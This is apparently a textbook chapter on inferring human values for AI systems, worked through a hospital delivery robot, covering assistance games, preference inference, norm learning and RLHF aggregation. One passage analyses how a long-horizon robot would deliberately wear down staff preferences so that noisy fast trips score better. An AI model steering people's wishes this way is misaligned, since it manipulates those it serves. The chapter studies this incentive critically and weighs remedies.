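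Suppose the night ward's staff want either speed, with probability 0.6, or quiet, with probability 0.4. We treat them as one person, which is reasonable only while they agree. A fast trip is noisy, so making one when they want quiet is much worse than making a slow trip when they want speed. The robot can also ask before it sets out, which takes time and attention worth 0.5.

| Plan | Ward wants speed (0.6) | Ward wants quiet (0.4) | Average |
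|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | +4 | −10 | −1.6 |
| Go slowly | +1 | +3 | 1.8 |
| Ask, then choose | +3.5 | +2.5 | 3.1 |

A robot that treats the person's more likely wish as certain goes fast and averages −1.6. If it accounts for its uncertainty, it goes slowly and averages 1.8, and if it asks first, it averages 3.1. Going fast without asking beats going slowly only when the probability of "speed" exceeds 0.81. The average of 3.1 assumes that the person answers truthfully and accurately. If the answer is wrong one time in ten, asking still averages 2.4, but it is better than going slowly without asking only if the answer is right more than about 81% of the time.

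These averages depend on putting the two wishes on a common scale, which can't be worked out from the ward's choices alone. A ward that wants quiet prefers slow trips whether the two rewards are −10 and +3 or −1 and +0.3. But with the smaller numbers, going fast would average 2.0 and going slowly 0.7, so the robot should go fast. A builder therefore has to find out both which kind of trip staff prefer and how bad a noisy trip would be.

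### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this problem a general form, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action, aᴿ is the robot's, and the value parameter θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both know the prior probability of each possible θ. Both see the physical state s and each other's actions.

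Sharing the reward avoids a flaw in the simpler approach of copying a person's goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't come to want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always for the human to get what she wants, and learning about θ only makes it better at achieving this.

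Now hold the human's policy fixed, and let πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) be the probability that a human with value parameter θ takes action aᴴ in state s. From the robot's side she is then part of the environment, and the robot faces an ordinary POMDP:

- The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), of which the robot sees only s.
- If the robot takes action aᴿ, the pair (s, θ) leads to (s′, θ) with probability Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summed over the human's actions. θ stays the same.
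- The observation is the human's action together with the new physical state.
- The reward is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), averaged over the human's actions.

The belief update for θ is Bayes' rule with the human's policy as the observation model:

b′(θ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ′) b(θ′)

The physical transition model cancels out, because the corridor responds to an action the same way whatever the ward wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem an assistance POMDP and credits the equivalence to earlier work by Shah and colleagues. A builder can apply any of the methods for planning over beliefs to it, without a special rule about when to ask.

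Finding the best policies for the human and the robot together is harder. Because the two have different information, this is a Dec-POMDP, and solving general Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete. But θ is the only information they don't share, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the joint problem to a single-agent POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of s and θ. They also prove that the robot can act optimally using only the physical state and its belief about θ. The reduced problem is still large, because a planner has to choose a rule that gives the human's action for every possible θ. With ten values of θ and five human actions, there are almost ten million such rules for each action of the robot. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cuts the complexity by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that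 the human act optimally.

### Inferring values from behaviour

The update needs πᴴ, a model of how people with different wishes act. The usual choice is noisy rationality, which makes better actions more probable without ruling out mistakes:

πᴴ(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the expected return from taking action a in state s if the value parameter is θ. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost never errs. When β is positive, she is less likely to make a mistake the more expected return it would lose her.

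Suppose a nurse sets the robot's speed switch before a trip, and the rewards are those in the ward table. If she wants speed, the reward for "slow" is 3 lower than for "fast", and if she wants quiet, it is 13 higher. The robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that she wants speed, then sees her choose "slow".

| β | Chance of "slow" if she wants speed | Chance of "slow" if she wants quiet | Belief in "speed" afterwards |
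|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.998 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

One glance at the switch can therefore be almost conclusive evidence or no evidence at all, depending on β, which the builder had to assume. A higher β does not always make behaviour more informative. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β in a navigation task, the robot did best at an intermediate value. If the robot expected perfect choices, many different values of θ led to the same best path, so it could not tell them apart by observing that path.

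Noisy rationality also treats repeated mistakes as independent. Suppose the nurse wants speed but doesn't know that the switch has a fast setting. She leaves it on "slow" every night, and with β = 0.5 the robot's odds after five nights are about 3,300 to 1 in favour of quiet. The robot has treated five results of the same misunderstanding as separate evidence, the same error as counting one patch of glare five times. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated poor choices distort any inference that treats them as noise.

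Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in the game Minecraft and compared eight models of their play. The two models that only tried to maximize reward were by far the worst at predicting what the people did. In ten minutes they built nearly the whole house, while the people built 80% of it. Models trained to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, completing only 30% to 41% of the house in that time. The best compromise used imitation to guide a search for rewarding actions. It predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation and built about 75% of the house in ten minutes.

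### What behaviour cannot settle

Better models of human error run into a limit that more data cannot remove. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns her wishes into actions, with all its biases. An observer sees only the result, the policy p(R). They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The nurse who always sets the switch to "slow" may therefore:

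- want quiet and choose well
- want speed and reliably choose the worst option
- want nothing in particular and act from habit
- want, for its own sake, to do exactly what she does

All four accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so even perfect knowledge of what she would do cannot separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot choose among these explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs turns a program for "wants quiet and chooses well" into one for "wants the opposite and chooses badly", so the two are about equally simple. The accounts based on habit, or on wanting whatever one does, are among the simplest, because a short program can construct them from the behaviour itself. The account that people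 would recognise as true probably needs a longer program, since it has to specify each bias and its strength, but this is a conjecture that they support with informal arguments. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any account short.

They conclude that a builder must add assumptions about what counts as a sensible choice or a plausible wish, which they call normative assumptions and which no observation can supply. Noisy rationality is one of them. It rules out the nurse who reliably picks the worst option, but using it means misreading systematic mistakes. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids writing down a choice model by training on examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward. This method still depends on normative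 assumptions, made by whoever decides which rewards are correct.

Even if the robot asks people what they want, it must interpret their answers, which are also behaviour. It learns something from "quiet, please" only if it assumes that people mostly say what they want. That assumption is much easier to accept than a detailed theory of why a nurse touched a switch.

### When the person cannot see everything either

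Inference can go wrong for a simpler reason if the robot overlooks that people also act under partial observability. Suppose the robot knows that supply room A is empty, and a nurse walks there. Beforehand, she was equally likely to want bandages or a rest. If she wants a rest, she goes to room A half the time.

If the robot assumes that she knows A is empty, it gives her only a 0.05 chance of going there for bandages. Its belief that she wants bandages falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.09, so it leaves her alone. But she may not have been told that A is empty. If there is an 80% chance that she thinks A is stocked, and she would then go there for bandages 95% of the time, her overall chance of going to A for bandages is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The robot's belief that she wants bandages becomes 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.5) = 0.61.

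| What she wants and thinks | Before | Chance of walking to A | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandages, thinks A is stocked | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Bandages, knows A is empty | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Rest, thinks A is stocked | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Rest, knows A is empty | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The robot that assumed she knew what it knew lowered a 50% probability to 9%, and it would have become more confident each time she went to the empty room. The table also shows that she probably thinks A is stocked (0.91), so the robot may help her most by telling her that it isn't.

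The general method is to infer goals and beliefs together. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the noisily rational rule to the state the person believes to be true, and sums over the states and beliefs that could have produced her actions. Cognitive scientists have worked this way for some time. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2017 framework that treats people as POMDP planners whose beliefs may be false. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that standard methods for inferring rewards instead assume that people act almost optimally given how the task really works. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) infers another agent's policy from observations of its environment and assumes full observability "for ease of implementation", but notes that the method should eventually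 use hidden states.

If the robot allows for false beliefs, it can explain almost any action by some belief, so it needs evidence about what the nurse has had a chance to see. If the log records that she passed the open door of room A an hour ago, the 80% might drop to 10%, and the same walk would leave the probability of bandages at 0.22.

### Inferring what someone has forgotten

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) infer biased beliefs that come from poor memory. Their simulated user walks through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the user has to remember it and go to the arm with the matching object. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of vanishing. The user otherwise plans well and takes its own forgetfulness into account.

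Different rates of forgetting produce recognisably different behaviour. A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the right arm. At a rate of 40% it takes extra looks, at 70% it sometimes turns back to check again, and at 100% it skips the room and guesses. An observer who assumed the user had perfect memory would mistake the return trips for confusion or a change of goal.

The inference method is a particle filter that tracks possible forgetting rates and, for each rate, what the user might currently remember. Over 100 steps, its average error in the forgetting rate fell below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% of the improvement in the first 45 steps. Some rates are hard to tell apart at first. In one run, the true rate was 0.4, but a rate of 0.6 also remained plausible until more evidence came in.

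An assistant that used these estimates could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or suggest the next move for a larger one. It learned to mostly leave users with good memories alone and to remind moderately forgetful ones shortly before the decisive turn. For users who would forget a reminder at once, it suggested the move. These results show that an observer can infer false beliefs from actions when it knows the user's goal, the layout of the maze and how memory fails. The nurse's case is harder because the robot knows neither her goal nor her beliefs. Nobody has yet tested the method on real people.

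### Actions that teach

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently to help it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly better. If the human ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1.00, but the robot learns that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint policy, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, although on her own she would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that takes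 her for an expert working alone will therefore misread her when she tries to teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) models both sides of this exchange, with the human choosing informative actions and the robot interpreting them as such.

Computing these policies is usually intractable, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which one human action is enough to reveal the goal. In the paper's example, a human and a robot have two blocks left to place, and the human moves first. Shape X needs both blocks at the side, while shape Y needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

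Suppose she wants X, the robot gives X a probability of 0.3, and she puts her block at the side. A literal robot assumes she acts as if she were alone, so it expects someone who wants X to always start at the side and someone who wants Y to start there half the time. Its probability for X rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.46. This is still below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes Y. If she had started on top, the robot would have concluded that she wanted Y. Whenever the robot's initial probability for X is below one third, she cannot get X, however rationally she acts.

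A pragmatic robot assumes that the person has anticipated how a literal robot would respond. Someone who wants Y would then start on top, because this removes all doubt and loses nothing. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the person wants X, and it completes the right shape. The method works in one step when every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't interfere with the task. A computer can check these conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of combinations of goals, human actions and robot actions.

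The pragmatic robot can misread a human who isn't signalling. If she wants Y and picks a starting place at random, it will be wrong half the time. With the beliefs above, it would build the right shape in 65% of games with a human who never signals and in all games with one who always does. The literal robot would do so in 70% of games with either. The pragmatic robot therefore does better on average if more than one person in seven signals, but it does worse for the people who don't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it also gives people more control, since someone who learns the signals can achieve any goal.

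### Learning to assist

Earlier assistance games were mostly toy problems with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together by placing and breaking blocks, but only the human can see the plan. When the assistant was trained with PPO, a standard learning method, it learned early on to do almost nothing, because wrong blocks earned negative rewards. Even an improved version built only 7% of the house.

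AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict, from the history, which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A tree search then uses both predictions to choose the assistant's moves. In simulation, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of times the human placed or broke a block from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. It also learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player broke one or two misplaced ones.

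Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but have not tested, training language models in the same way, with a hidden task in place of the house and messages in place of blocks. The assistant would be rewarded for completing the real task after several turns, so asking what the task is could help it earn the reward.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) establishes limits on what learning can guarantee in a game that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current θ and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both learn what reward they earned. They start with no common language, so they have to develop one as they play. Even with ten possible values of θ and five actions per player, there are 30 billion pairs of policies, too many to try.

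They give efficient learning rules for both players, under which the average reward in the long run reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists expect. Progress towards the 63% may be slow, because halving the guaranteed shortfall per round takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. The assistant may use any of a broad family of learning rules, but the human has to follow a particular one, which a busy nurse will not do. The guarantee is therefore more useful for understanding how hard it is to coordinate than for predicting how well a hospital robot would do.

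### When there is no preference to find

All these methods assume that θ exists and that the person knows it. A nurse may have no settled preference between a fast delivery for one patient and unbroken sleep for another. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single reward function can represent those values, because a reward function ranks every pair of outcomes.

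The robot's uncertainty about θ is easy to confuse with a gap in the nurse's own preferences. If she chooses between the two kinds of trip ten times and picks "fast" six times, a noisily rational model infers a slight preference for speed. But she may have been unable to compare the options and picked one only because she had to. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that someone who is forced to choose in this way will look irrational to the robot, since she may reverse her choice when the same options come up again. The same problem arises when companies train language models on people's choices between two answers without letting people say that they cannot compare them.

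A tester could add a small bonus to one option to see whether the nurse is indifferent between the options or finds them incomparable. If the nurse were exactly indifferent, she should choose the option with the bonus, whereas if the options were incomparable, the bonus might change nothing. But the test is weak, because a nurse who chooses noisily would also barely respond to a small bonus. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) similarly argues that behaviour alone does not reveal why a choice was hard.

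Benavoli and colleagues reply by dropping the requirement that preferences be complete. The robot keeps several reward functions for one person and treats an option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. With the ward's two wishes as the reward functions, going fast scores 4 and −10, while going slowly scores 1 and 3, so neither is better. A slow trip that also reached the ward sooner would score higher on both than an ordinary slow trip, and the robot could choose it without asking. The method prevents the robot from inventing a preference, but it does not settle what the robot should do when the reward functions rank the options differently. *The Specification Trap* objects that in such cases every choice sacrifices something that matters. The robot can still hand the decision to the nurse, who has the authority to make it even if she has no preference to report.

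### When preferences change

People also discover what they want by trying things. A new night nurse may set the robot to "fast" to find out how loud it is, and a robot that treats this as a settled preference will misjudge what the nurse wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested simulated people who were still learning which options they liked. Assistance helped most of them when the assistant's model included their learning. When the assistant assumed they already knew their preferences, the simulated people could end up worse off than with no help.

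Modelling what people want is harder still if the robot can change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP so that an action can alter θ as well as the physical state. Including θ in the state lets the robot predict such changes, but it doesn't settle which θ to use when judging the result.

Suppose the ward staff want quiet, but after ten noisy nights they would stop minding the noise and come to prefer speed. If each night is scored by the staff's preferences on that night, a fast trip earns −10 on each of the first ten nights and +4 on every later one, while a slow trip always earns +3. Compared with going slow, going fast loses 130 over the first ten nights and gains 1 a night from then on, so it breaks even after 140 nights and is ahead by 225 at the end of a year. A robot that plans a year ahead will therefore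 deliberately change the staff's preferences, although nobody programmed it to influence anyone.

| Which wishes judge the year | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those the ward has on each night | Goes fast | Rewards wearing people down |
| Those it has at the end | Goes fast | Ignores everyone who objected earlier |
| Those it had at the start | Goes slowly | Ignores a genuine change of mind |
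| All those it might come to have | Keeps to slow trips | May rule out every improvement |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Even a person's initial wishes are not a safe standard. In one of their examples, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that follows that ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes. Planning only one step ahead does not remove the problem either, because the reward from clickbait is immediate and the harm comes later.

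Their partial reply is unambiguous desirability, the rule in the last row of the table. The robot may act on people's wishes only if, under every θ they could come to have, the outcome is at least as good as if it did nothing. In the ward, if slow trips are the existing routine and so count as "doing nothing", the rule forbids the noisy campaign because staff who still want quiet would object. It would allow quieter wheels, which nobody would mind. Where the possible wishes conflict sharply, doing nothing may be the only option the rule allows.

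Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a learning guarantee with a similar limit. It holds when θ changes from round to round, as long as the changes do not depend on what the assistant does. They also prove that when the changes do depend on the assistant's actions, there are fundamental limits to learning the best assistance. A builder can therefore let the hospital robot adapt to a ward whose wishes vary with the shift or the season, but should check whether the robot's trips are changing those wishes, for example by comparing wards that have the robot with similar wards that don't.

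## Modelling values that a group shares or disputes

So far we have treated the night ward as one person, and the robot's probability of 0.6 for "speed" has represented its uncertainty about what that person wants. But a ward has many staff, and 0.6 could also mean that 60% of them asked for speed in a survey and 40% for quiet. Or it could represent a manager's uncertainty about what is right, such as whether a patient's unbroken sleep matters more than a prompt delivery. A planner that stores only the number will treat all three cases the same way.

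Asking first earned an average of 3.1 because it can settle what one person wants, but it can't settle a disagreement between people. Suppose the robot asks one member of staff at random and does what that person wants. It hears "speed" 60% of the time and goes fast, although 40% of the staff want quiet. Averaged over everyone on the ward, the result is 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.4 × 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.74, which is worse than going slowly without asking.

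Surveys still help to establish how many people want each option. If 12 of 20 people sampled from a large staff want speed, and every split between speed and quiet was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 19% chance that most of the staff want quiet. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on how the hospital makes decisions.

### Three rules for one ward

Suppose the survey is now complete and correct. A fast trip is worth +4 to each person who wants speed and −10 to each person who wants quiet. A slow trip is worth +1 to each person who wants speed and +3 to each person who wants quiet.

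| Rule | Go fast | Go slowly | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60% in favour | 40% in favour | Fast |
| Highest average payoff | −1.6 | 1.8 | Slow |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | −10 | +1 | Slow |

Taking the highest average is the utilitarian rule. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) links the rule about the worst-off to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. All three rules start from the same facts, so no further observation can decide between them, and somebody has to choose one for the robot.

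The average also needs a common scale for different people's payoffs. As when the ward counted as one person, cutting the payoffs for "quiet" to a tenth would make going fast the better choice, although each person's preferred trip would stay the same. Some builders avoid this problem by putting everyone on the same scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's set of weights to the same length and then averages them. A similar step in the ward would give each person 1 for the trip they prefer and 0 for the other, so the average would be 0.6 for fast and 0.4 for slow, the same as the vote. Equal scales are also a moral choice, because people who lose a night's sleep then count no more than people who wait a few extra minutes.

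### What a value system contains

A vote records which trip people prefer but not why. Researchers in multi-agent systems represent the reasons with a formal value system. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) defines a value system by four parts: a set of values, a set of alternatives, a judgement of how well each alternative serves each value, and a weight for each value. The judgements define what each value means in a particular setting, which is often called the value's grounding. The weights add up to 1 and rank the values by importance.

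Most nurses score a fast trip by the robot 1 for prompt care and 0 for rest, and a slow trip 0.4 and 0.9. A nurse who gives prompt care a weight of w and rest a weight of 1 − w then scores the fast trip w and the slow trip 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w), so she prefers the fast trip if w is above 0.6. Two nurses with weights of 0.7 and 0.5 prefer different trips because they disagree about how important the two values are. Another nurse might also have a weight of 0.5 but think that the robot disturbs hardly anyone, and so score the fast trip 0.7 for rest. She prefers the fast trip, by 0.85 to 0.65. She may disagree with her colleagues only about how loud the robot is, and they could resolve that by spending a night beside the corridor.

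*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives medicine as an example of a field where people can agree on what values such as autonomy mean but prioritise them differently. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues make the same assumption in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025). Their algorithm looks for one shared meaning of the values, called a grounding, and several groups of people who weight those values differently. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, refits the weights, and repeats both steps.

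They tested it on 388 people in Switzerland who had each chosen between two train journeys nine times. One set of weights for everybody predicted 80.7% of the choices, two sets 81.5% and three sets 84.5%. With three groups, about 262 people cared mainly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the sample, although the algorithm had no information about why people travelled. This is some evidence that the groups are real, but going from one group to three improves the prediction by only about a third of a choice per person, and the fit kept improving as the researchers allowed more groups. They also defined comfort themselves, and left its meaning open in the 28% of cases where fewer changes of train came with longer waits between trains.

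In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to sequences of decisions. They represent the reward as a vector with one entry per value and give each group its own policy. They have tested this version only on simulated people.

The number of groups also depends on how far people will compromise. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used data on 876 residents of a Dutch municipality who had evaluated six energy policies. In their method, people join a group only if the distance between its shared judgements and weights and their own stays within a set limit. The strictest limit produced 45 groups, and looser ones produced 8, 3 and 1. With eight groups, one group's favourite policy was another's last choice. They derived the limits from the distances between participants,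 so the results do not show how far these residents would have compromised.

Dividing people into groups solves the problem only if the groups can have different policies. If everyone who wants quiet works in the east wing, the robot can go slowly there and fast elsewhere, for an average of 3.6. If the groups share one corridor, the hospital still has to choose one speed for everyone.

### Learning a group's norms

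A newcomer to a ward seldom receives a list of its values. What the newcomer can see is how people behave, and from that it may be able to infer the ward's norms, the rules that members of a group expect each other to follow. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, treat this as belief updating. The learner assumes that the others pursue their own goals but may all be obeying the same hidden norms. When it sees them take action a in state s, it updates its belief in each possible norm ν separately:

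P(ν | a, s) ∝ π(a | s, ν) P(ν)

Here π(a | s, ν) is the probability that a noisily rational planner who obeys ν would take action a in state s. Actions that seem to go against a person's own interest are the most informative.

Suppose the robot assigns a 5% probability to the norm "no trolleys past the bedrooms after ten". A porter takes the long way round 90% of the time if the norm exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Each porter who takes the long way multiplies the odds by 4.5, so after four of them the robot's probability for the norm is 96%. A porter who goes past the bedrooms divides the odds by eight.

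Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a game in which agents gather apples and have to keep a river clean. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and a learner that could see everything considered 68 possible ones. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the true norms on average. Earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were true. For example, the others kept the river clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty and concluded that moving then was forbidden. It also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, which farmers often tried and failed to fulfil.

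When the researchers replaced old agents with new ones, a prohibition on overeating apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties attached to particular roles could die out even when agents lived for 600 steps. Groups that started with no norms still came to share some, because each agent took the others' experiments as evidence of norms. Many of these norms served no purpose. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), which applies similar methods to medical data, also notes that such learners can pick up useless or irrational norms.

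These experiments did not include punishment, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions could both provide evidence of a norm and give people a motive to obey it. Suppose a nurse in the ward scolds half of the porters who go past the bedrooms when a norm forbids it, but only 1% of those who do so when there is no norm. Seeing a porter go past and get scolded then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 50/8, or about 6, so a punished violation is better evidence for the norm than a porter obeying it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) conjectures that newcomers feel pressure to conform when they see others sanctioned.

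*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM agents make poor use of such evidence. The researchers placed agents in simulated cafés, shops and similar places, each with one hidden norm. The norms were arbitrary, so that a model could not already know them, and any violation brought an immediate public sanction. After 200 steps, the agent had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so its main difficulty was learning the norm. People reached 88%, but that figure counts only the best human attempt at each norm.

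The models learned mostly from their own violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed for 56 steps that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups, while 173 moves that broke this supposed rule went unpunished. Every real violation brought a sanction, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. The study did not include the newest models, which may do better.

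Even a correctly learned norm is weak evidence about values. Porters may keep to the long corridor because of a rule they all dislike, or one whose reason disappeared years ago.

### Pooling preferences from different people

Companies that train language models often treat many people's preferences as if they came from one person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a single score u to each answer:

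P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the disagreement is real, the scores, given enough data, rank the options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one drawn at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this happens because the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores and the win rates put the options in the same order.

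With only two kinds of trip, the Borda count is a majority vote, so pooled data from the ward would favour going fast and would not show the −10 at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so training teaches it to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grants.

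With three or more options, the result can depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds a slow trip on which the robot beeps at every door, and everyone likes this slightly less than an ordinary slow trip.

| Option | Comparisons won, two options | Comparisons won, three options |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 60% |
| Slow | 40% | 70% |
| Slow with beeps | – | 20% |

The ordinary slow trip now wins, although nobody has changed their preference between fast and slow. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a particular danger for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. The rule also rewards lying. If those who want speed pretend to prefer the beeping trip to the ordinary slow one, the ordinary trip's win rate falls back to 40% and the fast trip wins again.

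Pooling does no harm to the ranking when people's differences amount to the same kind of random noise for every option, since Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores then rank options by their average payoff. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone. In the ward, for example, payoffs of −10 and +3 produce the same comparisons as −1 and +0.3 but make a different trip best.

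Careless answers can help if people answer more carelessly when they care less. With the ward's payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and β again measuring how reliably people choose, the fast trip wins 54% of comparisons at β = 10 but only 45% at β = 5. It wins fewer at β = 5 because people who mildly prefer speed often pick "slow", while those who want quiet almost never pick "fast".

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this model of choice to measure how much pooling can lose. They define distortion as the best achievable average payoff divided by the average that the trained system delivers. In the ward, going fast yields 0.60 when 0.84 was possible, a distortion of 1.4. If each person makes just one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other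 mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this limit. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with β when training also limits how far the model may move from its starting point. But with two options, Nash learning also follows the majority of comparisons, so in the ward it too goes fast at β = 10.

### Learning a distribution of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to learn a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

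Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who answered, affects how good the option is. More data of the same kind would not make it narrower.

They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the model had no labels showing which criterion they had used. It still detected the mixture. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

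The distributions also allowed more cautious choices. The researchers used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model did so for 13% when it judged each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, and it was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness. The same model did so for 32% when it judged answers by their average score, so the improvement came from the caution and not from the distribution alone.

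If the robot knew the distributions for the ward, the same caution would make it go slowly, because 40% of the distribution for a fast trip lies at −10. It could not learn them from comparisons of just two kinds of trip, since many pairs of distributions would produce the same 60% win rate. Staff would have to compare many kinds of trip or report how much they mind the noise. Judging by the 1st percentile is also a moral choice, close to the rule about the worst-off, and it gives something like a veto to any group larger than 1%. Builders should first record who made each comparison, if they can, because this shows directly who disagrees with whom.

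### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The beeping robot is an instance of a general problem, which social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has examined since the economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951. With three or more options, no rule can turn people's rankings into a consistent group ranking and meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
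- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

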